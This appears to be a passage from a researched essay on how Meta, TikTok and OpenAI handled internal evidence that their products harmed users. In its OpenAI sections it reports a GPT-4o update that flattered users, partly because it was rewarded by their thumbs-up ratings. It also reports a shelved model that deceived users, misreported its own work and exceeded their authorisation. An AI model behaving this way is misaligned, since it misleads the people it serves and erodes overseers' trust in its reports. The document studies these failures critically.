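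Massachusetts calls Zuckerberg's statement about data false, since staff had prepared a summary of academic research and a paper on the experts' views for him. Zuckerberg may have meant that nobody had measured what these particular filters did to Instagram's users. The complaint describes research and expert opinion but mentions no experiment with the filters themselves. Meta could easily have run one while the temporary ban was in force, by restoring the filters for a random group of adults and comparing their answers about body image with everyone else's.

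The state also alleges that Meta kept the filters because removing them would have reduced the time people spent on the app. Shah's email shows that executives knew about this effect, but the reasons attributed to Zuckerberg are demand, lack of data and respect for users' choices. On this record, he disputed the finding of harm and did not ask for it to be tested. Meta has denied the states' allegations in court. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to a proposed settlement that would ban the filters for minors and hide the like counts on their posts.

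### Béjar's survey and the prevalence figures

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's Protect and Care team as a senior director of engineering until 2015, and returned as a consultant on well-being at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. During that second period Instagram ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a survey that asked about 300,000 users what they had come across in the past seven days. Every quarter Meta also publishes "prevalence", the share of all views that were of content breaking its rules. The Massachusetts complaint sets the two side by side for 2021:

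| Subject | Published prevalence on Instagram | All users surveyed | Users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Under 0.05% of views | 6.7% saw it | 16.9% saw it |
| Bullying | 0.05% to 0.06% of views | 28.3% witnessed it, 8.1% were targets | 48.7% witnessed it, 21.8% were targets |

The survey's 6.7% and the published 0.05% could both be accurate, although the complaint says the survey revealed exposure that was higher "by multiple orders of magnitude". Prevalence is a percentage of views, while the survey gives the percentage of people who remember at least one such experience in a week. Since each person views many posts, self-harm content can make up a tiny share of views and still reach a large share of people. If exactly 0.05% of views were of self-harm content, spread evenly among users, someone who viewed 140 posts in a week would have about a 7% chance of seeing at least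 one such post, and someone who viewed 1,000 would have a 39% chance.

Another difference is that prevalence includes only content that Meta judges to violate its rules, whereas survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as bullying. The survey can count cruelty that Meta's reviewers would miss, but it will also pick up misunderstandings and faulty memories, and people who have had a bad week may be keener to respond. The single published figure also did not show that self-harm content reached users aged 13 to 15 at two and a half times the overall rate.

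Prevalence is a reasonable way to track how well a company enforces its rules, but Meta presented it as a measure of harm. In 2019 the company compared it to testing the air for pollutants and described it as the percentage of times that "someone sees something that is harmful". A parent who read this beside a figure of 0.05% would be unlikely to guess that about one in five of the youngest users reported being bullied in a single week.

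On 5 October 2021, Béjar emailed the survey results to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other senior executives, Sheryl Sandberg and Chris Cox. He described "a critical gap" between the two measures and proposed that the company base its public statements on something closer to the survey. In a letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), six senators said his figures showed that more than half of Instagram's users had a bad or harmful experience each week.

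Massachusetts alleges that Zuckerberg never answered and that Meta continued to promote prevalence as its main measure of safety. The executives' reasons are unknown, though Béjar testified under oath that he believed they favoured prevalence because it gave a distorted picture. Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told jurors at a 2026 trial in New Mexico that the company removes the "vast, vast majority" of bad content, the Albuquerque Journal reported. Even if that is true, many teenagers could still have a bad experience every week. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that the published reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

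### TikTok's time limit

More than a dozen states sued TikTok in October 2024, alleging that it had designed its app to addict children. Kentucky had blacked out parts of its complaint, but journalists at Kentucky Public Radio could read them by copying and pasting the text. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that a judge later sealed the whole document. Most of what the public knows about TikTok's research therefore comes from press reports on a complaint that quotes or summarises internal documents. The samples and methods behind the findings are mostly missing.

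According to Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges*, an internal TikTok group called TikTank reported that compulsive use was "rampant" on the platform. Another document, quoted by 9to5Mac, stated that such use interferes with sleep, school, work and "connecting with loved ones". Meta's research on the same problem gave numbers rather than a description like "rampant". An internal presentation from August 2022, cited by the New Mexico court, estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

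In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, but teenagers who reached it could enter a passcode and keep using the app. In TikTok's own experiment, average use by teenagers fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%. The state alleges that TikTok did not try to improve the tool after seeing this result.

The complaint also says that TikTok judged success by three measures, listing "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" first, Louisville Public Media reported. None of the three was a reduction in teenagers' screen time, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. A project manager wrote that the "goal is not to reduce time spent", and another employee said the aim was to raise daily users and the return rate, according to The Daily Star's *Leaked TikTok Court Docs Reveal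 Time Limit Tool Failed*.

TikTok limited how far the tool could reduce teenagers' time on the app, in effect applying a guardrail metric to a safety feature. An executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the tool on condition that it had minimal impact on the company's "core metrics", ABC17 News reported. The company also planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have left the average at about 98 minutes a day, far above the 60 minutes that the tool was supposed to encourage.

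Instagram had a similar tool, "Take a Break", which suggested that users stop after scrolling for a long time. Massachusetts alleges that users dismissed the suggestion 40 times as often as they followed it, and that Meta's employees knew this. Weak results don't prove bad faith, since people often ignore advice they have asked for. But under TikTok's criteria, if the complaint reports them fairly, the company could count its tool as a success even if it didn't help anyone spend less time on the app.

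TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. He cited the default time limit as one of several safety features the company had introduced voluntarily. The missing context could matter, particularly if it included the other two measures of success or later changes to the tool. Because the complaint is sealed, TikTok is best placed to provide that context.

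## What happened when OpenAI's usage data and its expert testers disagreed?

ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas Facebook, Instagram and TikTok choose which posts people see, so an optimisation target can change what ChatGPT tells its users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

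OpenAI's post-mortem, published on 2 May 2025, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) both cover the decision. For the second, a New York Times article, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Neither account includes the test results or the internal messages, so the story of the launch relies on the company's statement and employees' recollections.

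### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI takes a model that has already had its general training and adjusts it using examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

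The April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a new signal can change which answer scores higher, even if the old signal stays the same. OpenAI did not give the weights, so this example uses invented numbers and treats the total as a weighted average. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58 if the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, but loses by 0.70 to 0.65 if it counts for half.

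The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In some cases memory made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the post-mortem, gave a simpler first explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone felt just after reading an answer, not whether they later regretted taking the advice. Employees similarly told the New York Times that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts mentions an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

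### The launch decision

OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial" because some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI treats returning users as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

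OpenAI used the thumbs ratings to help train the model and the return rate to help choose between finished versions, so flattery could gain an advantage at both stages.

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these with some users, and a version that staff came to call HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of these gains.

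HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which are long conversations with expert staff. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran these checks. A member of the team told the New York Times that HH felt off, saying it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The testers had no measurements to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on chatbots that mirror their users, but that work was not yet part of the launch process, which had no test for sycophancy. The company did have tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI later said it had to choose between withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" and trusting the positive evaluations and A/B tests.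 It launched the update, and said a week later that this was "the wrong call".

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every such concern might release very little. But OpenAI could have tried to measure what its testers had noticed. For example, it could have shown the model the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared the verdicts. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Neither account says whether anyone at OpenAI proposed delaying the launch to build such a test.

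### What had the testers flagged?

In both accounts, testers had doubts and OpenAI overrode them. The accounts differ on three points, including how specific the doubts were.

| Question | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers report? | Some said the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. | Model Behavior found HH too eager to validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. |
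| Which user data favoured the launch? | The users who tried the model seemed to like it. | Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. |
| What did OpenAI restore? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic |

If the testers only disliked the model's tone, then OpenAI was worried about sycophancy in general but missed it in this model. If they had identified the sycophancy in a Slack channel before the launch, then some staff had found the problem, and the people who decided to launch gave it too little weight.

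Both versions could be literally true. The channel may have been separate from the formal testing, or the testers may have classed excessive praise as a matter of "tone and style", the concern OpenAI does acknowledge. Three employees described the channel, but only months after the failure had become notorious, when they could easily have remembered a vague unease as a clear warning. The dated messages would settle the matter. If the employees are right, the post-mortem understated what OpenAI's staff had said.

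The post-mortem also omits the rate at which users returned. It lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests measure, but in explaining the launch it mentions only that users liked the model. A reader would not learn that OpenAI had weighed the warning it rejected against a measure in which it had a commercial interest.

Some of OpenAI's staff had worried about this combination for years. In 2020 they looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, after many users became attached to them. Employees disagreed over whether to allow it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky, while others said adults should be able to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users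 had been foreseen.

### A reversal within days

Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

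Facebook took more than a year to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero after its data scientists' findings about it. One reason OpenAI acted faster is that anybody could see the fault in ChatGPT by asking a single silly question, while a feed's effect on political parties appears only when someone compares many posts over a long period. OpenAI also had an earlier model ready to restore, and could withdraw HH without giving up its target. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback, but it kept tracking the return rate.

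OpenAI's Model Behavior team had given its warning before the launch, but the company reversed the launch only when the public reached the same judgement.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults could each stop a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH. But OpenAI didn't say in the post who would decide, or how strong an unquantified warning would have to be. It also planned to let some users volunteer for an earlier trial, and to publish the known limitations of small updates.

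### The version that OpenAI restored

After the failure, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted on X that ChatGPT's most recent updates had left it "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those updates included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, and hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot every day.

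This is the case's clearest example of OpenAI keeping a known fault. Altman had publicly acknowledged the behaviour. The post-mortem, which described HH as the more sycophantic version, warned that this kind of behaviour could affect mental health, make users emotionally dependent and encourage risky conduct. But the recorded reason for keeping GG was its ability, and nobody is reported to have defended it for its return rate.

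OpenAI knew much less about the consequences. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The record therefore supports the claim that OpenAI knowingly kept a sycophantic model, but the claim that it knowingly kept a harmful one would require evidence that its executives had heard about the harm and believed it was real.

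In March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and by late November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade"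 in long conversations, and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

These cases show how serious the worst outcomes were, but not how common they were or whether the people would have been safe with a less agreeable chatbot. They also make it hard to treat HH as an isolated error, because Raine's conversations about suicide began weeks before HH was released.

### What OpenAI measured

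A month before HH, OpenAI had published its first research on how ChatGPT affects users emotionally. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for 28 days. The team included seven researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four from OpenAI. They asked each participant to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

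People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the study and socialised less with other people. They also depended on it more emotionally and showed more signs of compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for people's earlier scores on the same questions.

The study assigned the voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have made participants lonelier, or people having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more. Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly, and so did socialising. Unlike a deactivation study, this one had no comparison group living without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

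The paper's results on voice are more mixed than the New York Times's report that it made no difference. People who used a voice did slightly better than those who typed for the same length of time, but heavy users lost that advantage. People with the expressive voice also averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the design itself must have lengthened the conversations.

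For the HH decision, the study was a reason to doubt that more use is always a good sign, but not a warning about HH in particular. It did not vary how much the model flattered people, and a user who comes back every day for five minutes raises the return rate without being a heavy user.

OpenAI later estimated how many of its users show signs of serious distress in a single week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The right-hand column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's approximate total at the time.

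| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. The estimates are also fragile, because even a small error rate matters when counting something rare. If only 0.02% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found them all and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would also report 0.07%. A detector that missed many cases would make the estimate too low.

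Even accurate figures would not measure the harm that ChatGPT does, because some people with psychosis will use any service this large, and talking to ChatGPT may help them. OpenAI made the estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so they also do not show how users fared during the months when GG was in use.

Altman wrote that serious problems could arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the New York Times that this may understate the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two claims concern different groups, because many people may be vulnerable to a chatbot that always agrees with them while only a few show signs of a crisis in any one week.

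### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

GPT-5 became the default in August 2025. OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and led to less unhealthy emotional reliance. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

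OpenAI updated GPT-5 again in October. In difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, clinicians who worked with the company counted 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran an automated test on hard mental health conversations it had assembled after the August release of GPT-5. The October version met the company's standard 92% of the time. The August version, which OpenAI had introduced as an improvement on GPT-4o, met it only 27% of the time.

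OpenAI set that standard itself. It also chose the conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These tests concern people in distress or unusually attached to the chatbot, so they would not detect a model that praises a healthy person's hopeless business plan, which was the fault users had noticed in April.

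Some users found GPT-5 colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so it could give people more choice. Users could select a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

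A company can meet a goal like this without bringing back flattery, for example by offering better answers or a faster app. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report what OpenAI's teams did. But HH had won its test partly by bringing people back daily, which would also help meet the goal. The goal came from an executive who had overseen the April update and had just told staff that the safer model was less popular.

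On 27 October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. If a poor result can stop a launch, these tests work as guardrail metrics, and a future model like HH would have to pass them however well it did on daily use. GPT-4o remained available to some users until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

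### A launch that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision about another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

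The tests found more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model, including cases in which it did not accurately disclose what it had done. In The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as on "model laziness". But it fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them.

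OpenAI kept its 2025 promise by giving up a model because of how it behaved, even though the model was better in at least one useful respect. The post-mortem had listed deception among the faults that could block a launch. Before HH, the company had mainly used its deception tests to track progress.

The testers were in a stronger position this time, because they could compare the model's deception with its predecessor's. The company also had more to fear from a mistake, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can act on other people's computers, whereas a chatbot that flatters gives bad advice. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways, though IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that nothing in the reports links those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra. The reports also don't say whether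 users had tried the model in an A/B test, so OpenAI may not have faced the choice it faced with HH, between its testers and a higher return rate.

The newspapers that broke the story gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IANS, OpenAI had not said whether the model could meet its safety requirements.

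## How strong is internal research as evidence of harm?

Companies have often responded to damaging findings by calling the research weak. That objection was partly right about Instagram's slide on body image, which reported survey results. Surveys of that kind cannot show how people would feel if they used a product less. A deactivation study comes closer to showing this, because it randomly chooses people to stop using a service for a time and compares them with people who continue. Meta began such a study, called Project Mercury, but ended it after a pilot.

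### Project Mercury

Most of what the public knows about Mercury comes from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that US school districts suing Meta and other platforms filed that November. It quotes short excerpts from internal documents. The documents were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company objected only to how much the districts wanted to unseal.

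Meta designed the study in late 2019 with the survey firm Nielsen. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group kept using them as normal. Surveys would cover well-being, polarisation, news habits and daily social contact. Meta would combine the answers with its own logs and data from participants' smartphones. Staff called the study "one of our first causal approaches" to the question and thought it was much better designed than outside studies.

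After a week without Facebook, people in the pilot said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that they compared themselves less with others, according to slides from September 2020. The districts' brief doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was or how easily chance could have produced it.

Meta then halted the project. One internal explanation was that the answers resulted from "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether anyone could really claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

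In the most quoted comment, an employee asks how it would look "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak", and compares Meta to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were bad and kept the information to themselves. The wording suggests the results were not yet in, or at least not final, so the comment is good evidence that staff feared exposure but poor evidence of what the study found.

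Stone replied, in a statement quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), that Meta had designed the study "to overcome expectation effects" and had first run a pilot to see whether its methods worked. "Unfortunately, they did not," he wrote. In his view, the pilot showed only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether the company could determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No". The pilot is weak evidence for this accusation, since the brief doesn't mention teenage girls taking part. But the senators asked only about a correlation, which can be studied without an experiment. Meta had already matched survey answers to usage logs for 20,000 Facebook users in 2018, so it had a way to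 look for one. Stone said the districts' allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

### Expectation effects

An expectation effect is a change caused by people's beliefs about a treatment rather than by the treatment itself. Someone who has read that Facebook causes depression may feel better during a week without it because they expect to. Or they may feel no different but give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. A study of leaving Facebook can't hide the treatment from participants, as a drug trial can by giving both groups identical pills.

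Researchers can still reduce the problem:

- They can ask both groups to leave the service, one for much longer than the other, so that everyone believes they are in a deactivation study.
- They can put a few questions about mood into a long survey on another subject.
- They can ask participants beforehand what they expect, and check whether only the people who expected to feel better did so.
- They can record behaviour, such as phone use at night, as well as feelings.

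Stone's summary implies that Meta made the third kind of check, but neither his quoted posts nor the brief gives any figures from it. The figures matter because expectations can exaggerate a real effect as well as create a false one. If believers improved a lot and everyone else improved a little, the smaller improvement would still need an explanation, which was the point of Clegg's question. Expectations can also work in the other direction, as when someone who loves Instagram dreads a month without it.

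A pilot's failure to control for expectations is a good reason not to run the same design on a larger scale, but a weaker reason to stop investigating. In the same month as the Mercury slides, Meta was recruiting for another deactivation experiment with outside academics, which used the first method on the list.

### The public experiments

In the best-known earlier study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had 580 people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and compared them with 1,081 others. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises the results: those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, watched more television, spent less time online and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, which is unlikely to be due to politeness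 towards researchers.

The experiment that Meta helped run in 2020 was about 20 times larger. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied adults who used one of the two services for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. These three questions were part of a long survey about politics.

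Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison group to study AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked more than 30 assistants on ChatGPT users' browsers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

| Service | Participants | Time away | Comparison group's time away | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
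| Facebook | 19,857 | Six weeks | One week | 0.060 standard deviations in emotional state |
| Instagram | 15,585 | Six weeks | One week | 0.041 standard deviations in emotional state |
| AI assistants | 625 | Two weeks | One day | 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less secure because it is statistically significant on its own, but not once the researchers correct for the 61 outcomes they examined, some of which would look significant by luck.

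These results weaken Meta's explanation of Mercury without refuting it. Leaving Facebook still had an effect in a study designed to reduce expectation effects, which had eight Meta researchers among its authors. But the average effect in seven earlier experiments was nearly twice as large, at 0.11 standard deviations, and expectations may have inflated some of those results. Allcott and colleagues say they cannot rule out that participants' awareness of the experiment affected their answers in this study too.

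The AI study is harder to explain by expectations alone, because participants became less lonely but did not report a significantly better mood. People trying to please the researchers might have reported improvements in both. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The study also included a group of people living without a chatbot, which OpenAI's work with MIT lacked. But it tested all AI assistants together, so it cannot isolate the effect of flattery or any other feature of ChatGPT.

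Both sets of results depend on what people did instead of using the platform. Phone data from the 2020 experiment showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they gained on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram figure therefore compares Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and is weak evidence of how using less social media would affect people. Participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main analysis, although the researchers weighted their answers to resemble those of regular users.

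Allcott and colleagues also re-estimated the effect from the same data without using the random assignment, by comparing heavy and light users or following individuals over time. As in Pandora's advertising study, these methods gave wrong answers and sometimes reversed the effect. The direction of the error was unpredictable, so a correlation in a company's logs may be misleading whether it suggests harm or safety.

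### What a few hundredths of a standard deviation means

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. An increase of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution to just above 52% of people.

Participants reported how often they had each feeling on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time", and the average effect across both services and all three feelings was 0.038 of a step. The average would be the same if 38 people in every 1,000 felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" and the other 962 didn't change their answers. A person deciding whether to leave Facebook for five weeks would have little reason to expect a noticeable change.

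The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that the study had found little evidence of harm to users. Other comparisons make the effect look more substantial. Psychological treatments such as mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The six weeks away also offset more than half of the fall in mood that the comparison groups reported around the election.

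Small shifts can add up across a population. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, their scores follow a bell curve, and the 5% with the lowest scores are in serious difficulty. Raising everyone's score by 0.060 standard deviations would reduce that share to about 4.4%, which is roughly 600,000 fewer people in serious difficulty. Most of them would already have been close to the cutoff and would have moved only slightly.

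This sum assumes that if everyone left, each person would be affected as if they had left alone. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why that may be wrong. A teenager who quits alone may feel left out because her friends still make plans on the app, but if a whole school quit together, the students might find other ways to meet. Quitting also differs from never joining. Someone who has learnt over two years to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so during a three-week break. The benefits could grow over a longer break, or fade as the novelty wears off.

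For these reasons Felton argues that small effects in such trials are little evidence against the theory that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health. Small effects are not evidence for the theory either. Trials that randomly assign whole groups, such as schools, would test it better. Most existing trials come from the United States and Western Europe. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for a worldwide trial, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

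### Harm to a small group

An average improvement of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that everyone improves by that much, or that one person in 20 improves by 1.2 standard deviations, a very large change, and nobody else improves. The same average can also include people who got worse. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants how two weeks without AI had affected their social lives, 41.5% of the responses described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed results.

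In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 standard deviations from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group defined by age and gender. For Facebook, the effect was larger among people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. But the Instagram finding fits what the company's own surveys had suggested about girls, though the experiment included nobody under 18.

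People who were unhappier at the start, or who used the services more, did not benefit significantly more than others. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a minority is badly affected, because the researchers split participants at the midpoint. A badly affected 3% of users would have been grouped with another 47% who might have been fine.

The districts' brief says Meta's 2018 survey found mild "problematic use" among 55% of American Facebook users and severe problematic use among 3.1%. The company defined the problem as frequently feeling out of control or guilty about using Facebook, together with frequent damage to sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries used revised questions and found that 12.5% had the problem. The difference between 3.1% and 12.5% may be due as much to the changes in questions and countries as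 to Facebook.

Meta published the 3.1% figure as an "upper bound", a claim the districts call false. If the term covers only severe cases, as the internal definition suggests, the published figure matches the internal one, but readers did not learn about the 55% with milder problems. In his deposition, Zuckerberg accepted that even the smaller share was important, saying that 3% of billions of people is "a lot of people".

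Survey answers do not show that Facebook caused these problems. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people with problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a greater share of them. Notifications may have drawn them back, or their heavy use may have generated more notifications. Meta could have distinguished between these explanations by sending fewer notifications to a random half of this group.

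### Leaving a service and changing its target

A deactivation study measures the effect of a whole service, including things people like, such as news from friends, while a dispute about an optimisation target concerns only one part. Someone's well-being might be 50 out of 100 without a service, 60 with its present feed and 65 with a feed ranked differently. A deactivation study would correctly show that the service makes this person happier, but it would not measure the five points they lose because of the present target.

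If people feel better after leaving a platform, the cause could be its ranking, its notifications, its advertising or the hours they spent on their phones. A company that responded by changing its feed formula might change the wrong thing.

Experiments on ranking avoid this problem. They also largely avoid expectation effects, because users in an ordinary A/B test do not know that their feed has changed. Meta already ran such tests constantly. It could have added well-being questions to tests of feed weights and studied its targets without the weakness it saw in Mercury.

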